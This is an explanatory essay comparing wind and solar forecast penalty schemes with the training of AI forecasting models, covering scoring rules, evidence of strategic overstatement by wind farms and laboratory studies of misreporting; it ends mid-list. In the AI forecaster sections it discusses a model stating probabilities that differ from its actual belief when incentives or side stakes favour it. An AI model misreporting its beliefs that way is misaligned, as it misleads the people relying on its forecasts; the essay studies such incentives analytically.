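# What renewable forecast penalty schemes reveal about eliciting honest forecasts from AI

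## How a forecast becomes a payment

Renewable forecast penalty schemes are electricity grids' rules for paying or charging wind and solar generators based on how far their output differs from what they declared in advance. Supply and demand on a grid must match from moment to moment, and grids store very little electricity. The system operator keeps the two equal. In Great Britain, this is the National Energy System Operator (NESO). Mismatches occur all the time, and eSett, the company that settles them for the Nordic countries, attributes them to uncertain plans and to failures in generation, consumption and the grid. Wind and solar plants add to the uncertainty because nobody controls the wind or sunlight.

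A wind power firm whose income depends on the forecast it declares has a reason to declare whatever figure is most profitable. Under some payment rules that figure is the output the firm really expects, but under others it is higher or lower, and there is evidence that some firms worked this out. A similar problem has arisen in artificial intelligence, where developers train language models to state probabilities for future events and reward the answers by formula.

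### One half hour at a wind farm

Grids divide the day into delivery periods and settle each one separately, so a surplus at 2:00 does not cancel a shortfall at 2:30. British periods last 30 minutes. The EU standard is 15 minutes, according to the consultancy Compass Lexecon's *Assessment of the Imbalance Settlement Harmonisation Methodology* (2026).

An imaginary British wind farm has 100 megawatts (MW) of turbines, so at full power it would deliver 50 megawatt-hours (MWh) in the half hour that begins at 2 pm on a Wednesday. The steps in this example come from *The Electricity Trading Arrangements A Beginner’s Guide* by Elexon, which runs settlement in Britain, and the amounts are made up.

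On Tuesday the firm uses a weather forecast to estimate an output of 30 MWh. It sells that amount at the day-ahead price, which is the price for electricity sold the day before delivery. If the price is £50 per MWh, about the average that *Strategic behaviour by wind generators* (Intini and Waterson, 2023) reports for 2018 and 2019, the sale brings in £1,500.

By late Wednesday morning, a newer forecast is for 26 MWh. The firm buys back 4 MWh from other traders at £55 per MWh, or £220 in total, which reduces its commitment to 26 MWh.

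Gate closure is at 1 pm, an hour before delivery. By then the firm must have told the system operator how much it will produce, and it cannot revise the figure afterwards. This declaration, called the "Final Physical Notification" in Britain, is also 26 MWh. The operator compares all the generators' declarations with its own demand forecast, then instructs some plants to produce more and others less.

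Between 2 and 2:30 the wind is a little weaker than expected and the meter records 24 MWh. The firm is 2 MWh short of its schedule, the output it declared in advance for the period. The difference between metered output and schedule is its imbalance. Consumers still get their electricity because the operator finds it elsewhere, but the firm has to buy the missing 2 MWh at an imbalance price. Elexon works out this price from the operator's balancing actions. If it comes to £70 per MWh, the firm owes £140. The bill falls due 29 days after delivery, and Elexon repeats the whole calculation four times over 14 months as better meter data come in.

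The firm ends up with £1,140. If it had known on Tuesday that it would produce 24 MWh, it would have sold that amount and earned £1,200, so its forecast errors cost it £60.

If the imbalance price had been £30, the firm would have sold 2 MWh that it never produced for £50 each and replaced them for £30 each, making £40 from its error. Such gains are possible in Britain because it uses single pricing, which applies one imbalance price to both surplus and shortfall. Dual pricing mostly prevents them by charging for imbalances that worsen the grid's overall imbalance and paying no premium for those that reduce it.

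### What a wrong schedule costs the grid

In that last hour, the operator decides how much generation to buy or turn down, based largely on what generators have declared. According to NESO's *Guidance Note* (2026), more accurate declarations keep balancing costs down by letting the operator buy closer to what it needs. When the operator tells a plant to change its output, it pays for the change measured from the declared level. An inflated declaration therefore raises the payment for curtailment, an instruction to produce less than the plant could. Bloomberg estimated that this had added about £51 million to British bills since 2018, as reported in City A.M.'s *Ofgem to investigate claims of wind farms overcharging billpayers millions*.

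Inaccurate declarations can also make the grid less safe. NESO's *Types of Information Inaccuracies*, a one-page list from May 2024, covers four kinds of bad data and rates only declarations that are consistently above or below output as "High" for cost. It gives no figure for the damage, but explains that once the control room stops trusting the declarations, it uses its own forecasts to judge how much spare capacity it has, and the risk on the system rises. A plant that ignores its declaration can also disturb the grid's frequency when an instruction ends, because it returns to a level of output the operator didn't plan for.

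### Forecast, schedule and bid

Strictly, a forecast is a belief that assigns a probability to each possible output. A schedule is a single output figure that affects how much a firm is paid or charged. A bid is an offer to trade, such as the price at which a firm will sell tomorrow's output or accept an order to cut production. A firm can ask any price without misleading anyone about how much wind it expects.

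A firm that has to report a single figure must choose how to summarise its belief. Turbines shut down in very strong wind, so on a stormy day the firm might see an 80 per cent chance of producing 45 MWh and a 20 per cent chance of producing nothing. The average is 36 MWh, which is not one of the possible outcomes, and the median, or middle outcome, is 45 MWh. Either could be a truthful answer, depending on which was requested. A report is therefore honest if it matches what the forecaster believes, in the form requested. The British Grid Code calls for the firm's "best estimate of expected input or output", which sounds like an average, though most readers would not ask which kind of estimate it means.

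Britain also splits the schedule in two. A firm notifies Elexon of the volume it has sold, which determines its imbalance charge, and sends the system operator a physical notification of its planned generation. Both were 26 MWh in the example, but NESO accepts that a firm's commercial position may differ from its planned generation, so long as the physical notification remains the firm's best expectation. In the years that Intini and Waterson studied, no direct penalty enforced that condition. The settlement rules included a charge for wrong physical notifications, but its price was set at zero.

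A schedule that differs from a firm's best estimate is therefore not proof of deceit. A cautious firm may sell less than it expects to produce because it fears a high imbalance price. Some system operators also want firms to depart from balance. Compass Lexecon distinguishes between reactive and proactive balancing. A reactive operator lets firms run a surplus when the grid is short, or a shortfall when it is long, and then uses its own reserves to correct the remaining imbalance. A proactive operator acts earlier, using forecasts and the plans firms have submitted. It wants firms to stick to those plans because if a firm and the operator both correct the same shortage, they will overshoot.

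National rules follow this division between proactive and reactive operators only loosely. Of fifteen operators that described themselves to Compass Lexecon as proactive, five allow firms to take out-of-balance positions, while two of the five reactive ones work under rules that forbid it. A firm that submits a schedule different from what it expects can therefore be helping the grid in one country and breaking the rules in another. The term "misreporting" is best kept for cases where the recipient asked what the firm expects and got something else.

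### Telling error from misreporting

Suppose two wind farms each declare 26 MWh for each of four periods. One delivers 24, 28, 23 and 29 MWh, and the other delivers 24, 23, 24 and 23 MWh. Each farm's absolute errors total 10 MWh. If the signs are kept, the first farm's errors cancel to zero, while the second farm has overstated its output by 10 MWh.

NESO tracks net and absolute forecast error every month as a share of available capacity. Net error keeps the signs, so it measures persistent over- or understatement, while absolute error measures inaccuracy of any kind. Among British wind units, the mean net error fell by about half between 2023 and 2025, from 6.95 to 3.36 per cent, and the mean absolute error fell by about a third, from 14.03 to 9.10 per cent. Formal monitoring against published thresholds began only in March 2025, though consultation on them was under way in 2024. These figures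 are not enough to tell how much of the bias was deliberate, because a weather model that runs high at one site produces the same steady overstatement as a firm that deliberately inflates its forecasts.

To detect intent, researchers look for a bias that changes with the incentive. Intini and Waterson did this with 107 Scottish wind farms over 509 days in 2018 and 2019. The farms were paid for curtailed output at prices they set themselves, and the payments exceeded what they lost by not generating, so they stood to gain from declaring high output whenever curtailment was likely.

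The study first compared actual wind output with a national forecast, computed from wind speeds, that the farms could not influence. Relative to that forecast, output was higher when day-ahead prices were high and lower when imbalance prices were high. Weather does not respond to prices, so the farms' operators evidently had some ability to adjust output.

One hour before delivery, an honest forecaster's errors should average zero, with forecasts too high about as often as too low. The Scottish farms declared on average 7,518 MWh a day more than they produced, even after Intini and Waterson added back the output that the operator had ordered them not to produce. The excess was about 15 per cent of what they declared.

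Finally, they estimated each day's probability of curtailment from the wind forecast, electricity demand and the state of an undersea cable between Scotland and England that kept breaking down. Overstatement rose with that probability. A badly tuned weather model might be wrong every day, but there is no reason to expect its errors to grow when a cable fails.

This is good evidence, but it has a weakness. Curtailment happens mostly on windy days, when there is more output to overstate. The farms overstated by 7,807 MWh on days with curtailment and by 7,168 MWh on days without, but they declared two and a half times as much on the curtailed days. As a share of declared output, overstatement was lower on those days, at 11 per cent against 26. The cable offers a cleaner comparison because its failures had nothing to do with the wind. Overstatement was 16 per cent with the cable out and 13 per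 cent with it working. This small difference suggests that the farms overstated strategically, but a good part of the bias was there whatever the incentive.

Curtailment can also hide an overstated forecast, since nobody can meter what the farm would otherwise have produced. Market participants suggested to NESO that frequent curtailment instructions were masking some wind farms' inaccurate forecasts, and NESO has since excluded periods with such instructions when measuring forecast error.

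### The AI forecaster

An AI forecaster is a language model that takes a question about the future and answers with a probability. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post from March 2026 by the forecasting company Mantic, describes a typical one. Software agents gather relevant information, and the model reads it and states how likely an event is to occur before a given date. Mantic trained its model on about 10,000 such questions from a period after the model's knowledge ended, so the company knew outcomes that the model did not. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50 per cent earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100.

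The reward takes the place of the imbalance payment. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), which uses much the same method, the model produces four separate forecasts for each event. Once the outcome is known, a program scores all four and compares each score with the group's average. It then adjusts the model to make the reasoning behind the better forecasts more likely. Both projects use a proper scoring rule, a formula under which an honest forecast has the best expected score.

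These systems now forecast well enough for their honesty to matter in practice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) ranks several as statistically level with elite human forecasters, although the human predictions it uses date from 2024. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a contest in which ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead that could easily be due to chance.

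*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a distinction close to the one between error and misreporting. It trains a model that searches for its own evidence and splits the model's shortfall from an ideal forecast into two parts. The "information gap" is the loss from available evidence that the model did not find. The "reporting gap" is the distance between the best forecast that the evidence it has would support and the probability it states. The reporting gap is broader than misreporting because it includes bad reasoning, just as a wind firm with excellent weather data may still miscalculate its forecast.

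NESO expect a wind firm that combines trading with data submission to use the same models for both, so an investigator could compare the firm's trading forecast with its declaration. A language model keeps no second forecast for comparison. Its developer has only the stated probability and, later, the outcome, and must build the reward from those. A settlement body is usually in the same position, with a schedule and a meter reading. Both need a payment or reward that makes the report match the forecaster's belief.

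## What proper scoring rules guarantee, and on what conditions

A forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* and reports a probability *q*, which may or may not be the same number. After the outcome, a formula pays S(*q*, 1) if the event happened and S(*q*, 0) if it did not. When making the report, the forecaster therefore has an expected score of

*p* × S(*q*, 1) + (1 − *p*) × S(*q*, 0).

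The formula is a proper scoring rule if, for every belief *p*, no report has a higher expected score than *q* = *p*. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Strictness matters in practice because a flat fee of £10 per forecast is proper, yet a forecaster earns as much under it by entering a random number as by reporting honestly.

Neither version guarantees accuracy. A strictly proper rule governs what people report given what they know, but the quality of what they know depends on their skill. *Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers* (Koumpis, Kar and colleagues, 2026) credits this observation to Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the theory of subjective probability. Someone who wrongly believes rain is 90 per cent likely still expects to do best by reporting 90 per cent.

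### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Brier proposed the best-known rule in 1950 as a way to check weather forecasts. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the squared distance between report and outcome, so it is a penalty: (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it does not. The proof that it is strictly proper takes one line of algebra. The expected penalty is

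*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *q*² − 2*pq* + *p* = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not contain *q*, so the forecaster cannot change it. The term before it is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise.

The algebra also shows that misreporting raises the average penalty by the square of the gap between the report and the forecaster's actual belief. On a scale where the worst possible penalty is 1, a report 10 percentage points from that belief adds 0.01 on average, and a report 20 points from it adds 0.04.

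The logarithmic score, which Good introduced in 1952, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which is ln *q* if the event happens and ln(1 − *q*) if it does not. The score is never above zero, and higher is better. It too is strictly proper, because the slope of the expected score, *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), is zero only at *q* = *p*.

A forecaster who believes an event has a 30 per cent chance but reports 10 per cent incurs a Brier penalty of 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it does not. The expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25. The table gives the same calculation for three reports and adds a third formula, the linear score, which gives a reward of *q* if the event happens and 1 − *q* if it does not.

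| Report | Expected Brier penalty (lower is better) | Expected logarithmic score (higher is better) | Expected linear score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |

An honest report of 30 per cent has the best expected score under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, but the two rules treat errors differently. Under the Brier score, reports of 10 and 50 per cent are equally bad, because both are 20 points off. The logarithmic score is harsher on 10 per cent, because it heavily penalises giving a small probability to something that then happens. A report of zero brings an infinite loss if the event occurs.

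The linear score is not proper, even though it rises with the probability the forecaster put on what actually happens. For a forecaster who believes the probability is 30 per cent, the expected score rises as the report falls, reaching 0.70 at a report of zero. The best report is zero for any belief below 50 per cent and 100 per cent for any belief above it.

### A curve and its tangents

There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, and all of them have the same structure. Draw a convex curve G (one that bends upwards, like a bowl) over the probabilities from 0 to 1. For a report *q*, draw the straight line that touches the curve at *q*. The score is the height of that line at the right-hand edge if the event happens, and its height at the left-hand edge if it does not. In symbols, with G′ for the slope of the curve,

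S(*q*, 1) = G(*q*) + (1 − *q*)G′(*q*)

S(*q*, 0) = G(*q*) − *q*G′(*q*).

A forecaster who believes *p* but reports *q* expects a weighted average of the two scores, G(*q*) + (*p* − *q*)G′(*q*), which is the height at *p* of the tangent to the curve at *q*. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so the tangent that is highest at *p* is the one that touches the curve there. The forecaster therefore maximizes the expected score by reporting *p*. If the curve has no straight stretches, no other report does as well.

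The Brier score, with its sign changed so that higher is better, comes from the curve G(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*). The logarithmic score comes from G(*p*) = *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). The linear score's lines are not tangent to any such curve. They all cross at *p* = 1/2, and on either side of that point the highest line is one of the two steepest, which are for reports of 0 and 100 per cent.

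Koumpis and colleagues credit McCarthy (1956) and Savage (1971) with the general result, and Gneiting and Raftery (2007) with extending it to continuous quantities and to several quantities at once. Conversely, every proper rule for a yes-or-no event comes from some convex curve.

The penalty for a misreport is larger where the curve bends more sharply, so the choice of curve determines where lies are penalized most. The economist Paul Healy shows in his lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods* (2026) that the Brier curve bends equally everywhere, and that any other rule with scores between 0 and 1 bends less than it at some belief. So no rule on that scale penalizes small lies more than the Brier rule at every belief, and a designer who wants that has to raise the stakes instead.

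### Which error measure draws out which quantity

When the forecast is an amount, the best report depends on how the rule measures error. The wind firm on the stormy day had an 80 per cent chance of producing 45 MWh and a 20 per cent chance of producing nothing, so its average output was 36 MWh and its median was 45 MWh.

Suppose a firm believes its output has an 80% chance of being 45 and a 20% chance of being 0, so the mean is 36 and the median is 45. If the charge is the square of its error, scheduling 36 has an expected charge of 0.8 × 9² + 0.2 × 36² = 324, compared with 405 for scheduling 45. If the charge is the absolute error, the expected charge is 14.4 for 36 and 9 for 45. The same belief therefore leads the firm to schedule the mean under squared error and the median under absolute error.

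With squared error, as with the Brier score, the expected charge equals the squared distance between the report and the average, plus a term that doesn't depend on the report. The firm therefore minimizes its expected charge by reporting the average. With absolute error, raising the report by one unit reduces the error by one if output is above the report and increases it by one if output is below. This lowers the expected charge as long as more than half of the probability lies above the report, so the firm stops at the median.

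Now let the two directions carry different charges. Each MWh of output above the report costs *a*, and each MWh below it costs *b*. Raising the report by one unit saves *a* if output is above and adds *b* if it is below, so the firm stops where the probability of falling below reaches

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

This makes the best report a quantile, the value below which the outcome falls with a stated probability. When the charges are equal, the formula gives a probability of one half, so the best report is the median. If a shortfall costs three times as much as a surplus, the probability is one quarter, and the firm does best to report a figure it expects to beat three times out of four. On the stormy day, the best schedule is 45 MWh as long as a shortfall costs less than four times as much as a surplus. Above that ratio, the best schedule is zero, even though the weather forecast has not changed.

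Each of these charges is proper for its own quantity and misleading for the others. The linear score, for example, is 1 minus the absolute error, so it elicits the median. If a yes-or-no event is counted as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, the median for an event with a 30 per cent chance is 0. The linear score therefore works for medians but not for probabilities. The Brier score works for probabilities because it uses squared error, which elicits the mean, and the mean here is 0.3.

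Some summaries of a firm's beliefs cannot be elicited by any rule that scores a single number. Healy's slides give a test from Lambert, Pennock and Shoham (2008): if two beliefs have the same value of the summary, every mixture of them must have that value too. Variance, a measure of spread, fails this test. Certainty of 10 MWh and certainty of 40 MWh both have zero variance, but a belief that 10 and 40 are equally likely has positive variance. A rule can instead ask for the averages of the quantity and of its square, which are enough to calculate the variance.

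### The conditions

The proofs above assume that the score is the forecaster's only stake. The Scottish wind farms had another stake because they could earn money from curtailment. A 10-point lie worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.01, so even a small side payment can outweigh it. McCarthy's 1956 paper also states an assumption that later work mostly leaves unstated, that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is whoever pays for the forecast. The quotation comes from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025), which studies what happens without the assumption.

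Proper scoring rules also require an outcome that someone can observe. Nobody can meter what a curtailed wind farm would have produced, and surveys often concern opinions that have no right answer. Peer prediction mechanisms get around this by scoring people's reports against each other. In Prelec's 2004 "Bayesian truth serum", each participant gives an answer and predicts how common every answer will be. Answers that prove more common than the group predicted earn a bonus. In a large group, honesty is then each participant's best strategy, provided that everyone else is honest. This guarantee is weaker than that of a proper scoring rule, which doesn't depend on how other people behave. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that such mechanisms also assume a participant's satisfaction rises in direct proportion to the score.

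Ordinary scoring rules also need that assumption, and it often fails when the score is paid in money. Suppose a forecaster receives £100 minus £100 times the Brier penalty, and believes an event has a 30 per cent chance of happening. An honest report earns £51 if the event happens and £91 if it does not, or £79 on average. A report of 50 per cent earns £75 either way, and a cautious person might well prefer that. Risk aversion can also cause a smaller distortion. Someone who values money by its square root, a standard textbook model, does best by reporting about 35 per cent.

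One of economists' two main remedies is to pay in chances instead of money, so that the score sets the probability of winning a fixed prize. Because the only possible results are prize or no prize, anyone who prefers the prize wants the highest chance of it, however cautious they are. Sandroni and Shmaya show that this method also works for other payment schemes, including the truth serum. The version with a Brier-type formula is called the binarized scoring rule and has become a standard tool in experimental economics. The method assumes that people correctly combine two layers of chance, the event and then the lottery.

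*A Truth-Serum for Non-Bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) proposes the other remedy, which is to measure the distortion and undo it. The researchers first ask a person to report the chances of events whose chances are known. If the person reports 35 per cent when the chance is 30 per cent, a later report of 35 per cent for an event whose chance is unknown counts as 30 per cent. The example in their instructions is whether snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861. The method needs no theory of how people handle risk, but it is laborious because each person needs their own correction table with enough entries to be useful.

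### When only the winner gets a prize

Risk aversion moves reports towards the middle. A contest with a single prize makes them more extreme, because only the top score wins anything.

Suppose a prize goes to the entrant with the lowest total Brier penalty over ten tosses of a fair coin. An honest entrant reports 50 per cent every time and finishes with exactly 2.5. Fifty other entrants report 0 or 100 per cent at random on each toss. They incur a penalty of 1 for every miss, so they average 5. But a guesser with two misses or fewer beats the honest entrant. Each guesser has a 5.5 per cent chance of doing this, and at least one of the fifty will manage it in about 94 contests out of 100. The honest entrant therefore wins only about 6 contests in 100, despite being the best forecaster.

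The jump in reward between first place and second undermines honest reporting, but comparing entrants does not by itself. If each entrant earned their own score minus the average score of their rivals, honesty would still be optimal, because their own report would not affect the amount subtracted.

A proposed repair replaces the jump with a lottery for one point on each event. With *n* entrants and scores between 0 and 1, an entrant's chance of getting the point is 1/*n*, plus 1/*n* times the difference between their score and the average score of the others. Whoever collects the most points wins the prize. An entrant can improve their chance of a point only by raising their expected score, so under a proper scoring rule an honest forecast gives them the best chance of winning each point.

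Under this scheme, the best forecaster can easily lose a short contest through bad luck, though their probability of winning approaches 1 as the number of events grows. In a two-person version of the coin contest, the honest entrant scores 0.75 on each toss (1 minus the penalty of 0.25) and the guesser averages 0.5, so the honest entrant has only a 62.5 per cent chance of winning each point. The scheme also requires that news about one event does not change anyone's beliefs about the others. Questions about the same election or the same storm would break that condition.

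### What people did in the laboratory

The last condition is that forecasters understand the rule, or at least act as if they did. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested this at the University of Pittsburgh with the binarized scoring rule, under which risk aversion should not matter.

Students saw a red urn and a blue urn and learned the chance that a computer would pick the red one, for instance 3 in 10. They then had to state the probability of red. The answer was on the screen, so anyone who understood the rule and wanted the $8 prize should have copied it. The experimenters told everybody that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning. One group of 60 also saw the numbers behind that statement, with the screen showing their chance of the prize for each urn color as they moved a slider. Another 60 did not see these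 numbers.

Among students who saw the numbers, 41.5 per cent of reports were false, compared with 21.7 per cent among those who did not. The whole difference came from chances other than 50 per cent, where the rates were 52.8 per cent with the numbers and 20.3 per cent without them. False reports missed by 17 points on average, and in the group that saw the numbers they leaned towards 50 per cent.

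The payoffs suggest why. If the chance of red is 80 per cent, an honest report wins the prize 96 per cent of the time if the urn is red and 36 per cent of the time if it is blue. A report of 70 per cent wins 91 and 51 per cent of the time. This lowers the overall chance of winning only from 84 per cent to 83, and it can look better to someone who doesn't weight the two cases by their probabilities, because it loses 5 percentage points in one and gains 15 in the other. Several students wrote afterwards that they had stayed near 50 per cent because it guaranteed a 75 per cent chance of winning whichever urn came up.

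Other versions of the experiment fit this account. When a third group had a calculator that did the weighing for them, their reports no longer leaned towards the middle, although about a third were still false. A fourth group saw their chances of winning only after each round, and their rate of false reports rose from 21.7 per cent in the first two rounds to 34.2 per cent in the last two. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict who misreported. Danz and colleagues found the same pattern in an online test of the older quadratic rule, which pays money according to the Brier formula.

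Researchers still dispute how general the effect is. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre, which supports the statistics but adds no new participants. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a new experiment for 140 people but ended up with eight. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, found that revealing the incentives also increased false reports under a different payment method, and attributed this to misunderstanding. In online work summarised in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon found systematically larger errors with the binarized rule than when they simply asked people without paying for accuracy. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), who review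 such tests in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, conclude that the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

The main dissent is Healy and Kagel's *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*. They paired students at Ohio State University, had each pair agree on a report, and read the pair's chat messages for signs of deliberate misreporting. Errors on easy questions were far rarer than in Pittsburgh. When 12 of the 20 marbles in a jar were red, 96.6 per cent of people answering alone under the binarized rule correctly said 60 per cent, against 92.1 per cent of those who saw no payment details. In 8 of the 61 pairs under that rule, the chat showed a departure from a belief that one partner had stated, though Healy's lecture slides give a lower count. Mostly the students were confused, and according to Healy's abstract for a seminar at the University of Queensland,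 they often had no precise belief to report.

Healy and Kagel suspect that the Pittsburgh screen caused the misreporting, because its slider invited inexact answers and the displayed winning chances changed with every movement. The slider alone can't be the explanation, because the group that saw no numbers used it too, and in the group that saw them, the gap between easy and lopsided chances remained when Danz and colleagues allowed errors of up to 5 points. The changing numbers might explain the misreporting, but then the display of incentives did cause it, which is close to the original claim. Healy and Kagel ask readers not to say that the Pittsburgh result fails to replicate, since their own experiment differed in too many ways.

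Healy and Kagel also tested the linear score, under which the profitable report is 0 or 100 per cent. Nearly everyone told the truth anyway. On the jar question, 89.8 per cent of individuals and all 30 pairs gave the honest answer of 60 per cent. One student worked out that 100 paid better and still agreed to a report of 30 on the first question. Healy and Kagel attribute this honesty to a dislike of lying. If they are right, the honest reports they found under the binarized rule are not evidence that the rule produced honesty, since people were also honest under a score that rewards lying.

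Paying people for accuracy can still matter when they would otherwise not bother to think. In a randomised trial by Rholes, Wabitsch and two colleagues (2025), it cut the upward bias in reported inflation expectations by 3.4 percentage points and disagreement between participants by a third.

The two groups of researchers differ less in their practical advice than in their results. When Danz and colleagues described the payment method in words at the start and showed no numbers, the rate of false reports stayed at 24.5 per cent, not much above the rate with no description. Healy and Kagel similarly recommend explaining the mechanism in the instructions, keeping it off the decision screen, and telling people that the truth maximises their expected earnings. That may work for students with $8 at stake, but a wind firm with traders and a settlement bill every half hour will work out the formula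 for itself.

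## When surplus and shortfall carry different penalties

Under dual pricing, a wind farm that misses its schedule loses money only if its error made the grid's overall imbalance worse. But the farm has to choose its schedule before anyone knows whether the grid will have a surplus or a shortfall.

Britain had separate prices for surplus and shortfall from 2001 to 2015. Dent, Bialek and Hobbs (2011), in *Opportunity Cost Bidding by Wind Generators in Forward Markets*, describe how the prices worked in the later years. If firms had contracted for less generation than the country used, the operator had to pay some plants to produce more. Firms with a shortfall paid the average price of those purchases. Firms with a surplus, whose extra power reduced the gap, received the forward price, an index of recent market prices. If the country had too much power, the operator turned plants down. Firms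 with a surplus then received only the average price of those reductions, while firms with a shortfall bought their missing power at the forward price.

Suppose the day-ahead and forward prices are both £50 per MWh and the grid is equally likely to be short of power or oversupplied. The other prices in this table are made up.

| | Grid short of power | Grid oversupplied | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
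| Farm receives for each MWh of surplus | £50 | £10 | £30 |
| Farm pays for each MWh of shortfall | £150 | £50 | £100 |

In any half hour, only one kind of error costs money. The day before, though, the farm has to allow for both, so the average loss from each matters. Compared with selling exactly the right amount at £50, a surplus loses the farm *a* = £20 per MWh and a shortfall loses it *b* = £50.

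### Finding the best schedule

The farm sells its schedule at £50 per MWh, then sells any surplus at £30 or buys any shortfall at £100. Its expected income for a given output is therefore

50 × output − 20 × surplus − 50 × shortfall.

The first term depends only on the wind. The other two together form a weighted absolute error, so the best schedule is the *a*/(*a* + *b*) quantile of the farm's own forecast. Here that is the 20/70 quantile, or about the 29th percentile.

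Each MWh added to the schedule gains £20 if the farm ends up with a surplus and loses £50 if it ends up short. Write P for the probability that output falls below the schedule. The average gain is

20(1 − P) − 50P = 20 − 70P,

which is positive until P reaches 2/7.

Suppose the farm's forecast is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 40 MWh and a standard deviation of 10. At a schedule of 40, P is 50 per cent and scheduling another MWh loses £15 on average. At a schedule of 30, P is 16 per cent and scheduling another MWh gains about £9. The gain reaches zero at 34.3 MWh, which is the best schedule.

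Penalties average £279 per half hour at a schedule of 40 MWh and £238 at 34.3 MWh. The farm therefore earns £41 more per half hour, or 2.4 per cent, by understating its average output by 5.7 MWh. Doubling both penalties would double that gain but would not change the best schedule, because only the ratio between them affects it.

The formula assumes that the farm is too small to affect prices and that the penalties don't depend on how much it produces. The second assumption is doubtful because when one farm has less wind than expected, many others do too, and the grid is more likely to be short. Dent and colleagues show that a shortfall price that rises in calm weather lowers the best schedule, while a surplus price that falls in windy weather raises it. If the last power stations the operator calls on are much more expensive than the rest, the first effect is stronger and the farm should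 schedule less than the formula gives.

### What a reader can learn from the schedule

This payment rule is proper for the 29 per cent quantile, so an engineer who takes 34.3 MWh as the farm's average output will be 5.7 MWh too low. Across twenty such farms, the engineer will underestimate combined average output by 113 MWh, even though every farm has honestly reported the quantile it was paid to report.

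Britain could avoid this problem because the penalties applied to the volume a firm had sold rather than to its physical notification. A firm could sell 34 MWh and notify the operator that it expected to generate 40 without misleading anyone. When the same figure is used for both settlement and planning, the operator receives the quantile that minimises the firm's expected penalty.

The usual test for misreporting would also give the wrong answer here, because the farm's errors don't average zero. It produces more than its schedule 71 per cent of the time. The right test is whether output falls below the schedule in about 29 per cent of periods.

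A reader who knows *a* and *b* can interpret the bias but can't recover the average without also knowing how uncertain the farm's forecast was. A schedule of 34.3 MWh would imply an average of 37.2 if the standard deviation were 5 MWh instead of 10, and 42.8 if it were 15.

The farm's schedule also depends on the penalties it expects, and outsiders don't see those expectations. If the farm starts to worry about high shortfall prices, it schedules less even though its wind forecast is the same. At the extremes, the schedule contains no information about wind. Giannitrapani, Paoletti and colleagues, in *Wind power bidding in a soft penalty market*, point out that if shortfalls cost nothing, the best bid is the farm's full capacity, and if surplus earns the full price, the best bid is zero.

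In an auction, a firm that doesn't yet know the day-ahead price may submit a curve stating how much it would sell at each price. If the ratio between the penalties changes with the price, the curve reveals more than one quantile of the firm's forecast. The firm may even offer less as the price rises. Suppose the shortfall penalty is 20 per cent of the day-ahead price and the surplus penalty is £10 plus 30 per cent of that price. The firm's best offer is then the 71st percentile of its forecast at a price of £50, but the 67th at £100. Dent and colleagues note that some markets forbid curves that slope downward like this, to protect against market manipulation.

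### Strategies tested on market data

In British prices for 2008, Dent and colleagues found that firms could expect to pay about 1.2 times the forward price for a shortfall and to receive about 0.7 times the forward price for a surplus. Surplus was therefore the more expensive error, and the best schedule was the 60 per cent quantile. In 2004 the shortfall penalty had been about 40 per cent of the forward price and the surplus penalty about 30 per cent, so the best schedule was the 43 per cent quantile. With the same forecast in both years, the farm in the example would have done best to understate it in 2004, scheduling 38.2 MWh, and to overstate it in 2008, scheduling 42.5 MWh.

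Under the 2008 penalties, a firm lost little by ignoring the formula and selling its average forecast. Dent and colleagues considered a farm whose output averages half its capacity, with a standard deviation of an eighth of capacity. For that farm, the best schedule earns less than 0.2 per cent more than selling the average forecast, because the expected penalty hardly changes with the schedule near the optimum. If the shortfall price were five times the forward price, the best schedule would raise income by about half.

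Pinson, Chevallier and Kariniotakis (2007), in *Trading Wind Generation From Short-Term Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Power*, simulated a wind farm trading in the Dutch electricity market over a year and reported that strategies based on the full forecast distribution increased revenue. Such strategies also need a forecast of the penalties, so Zugno, Jónsson and Pinson (2013), in *Trading wind energy on the basis of probabilistic forecasts*, propose one that uses forecasts of both wind output and market conditions.

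Giannitrapani and colleagues used 150 days of data from 35 turbines at an Italian wind farm, fitting their strategies to the first 100 days and calculating profits for the other 50. They assumed a price of €72 per MWh for output, a penalty of €14.40 for each missing MWh, and no payment for surplus. With no tolerance for error, the best bid at these prices is the 83 per cent quantile.

They tried three ways of bidding:

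- A fixed bid took the best quantile from past output and repeated it every day.
- A forecast bid converted the predicted wind speed into power and offered that amount.
- A sorted bid used the wind forecast only to class the next day as low, medium or high output, then took the best quantile for days of that class.

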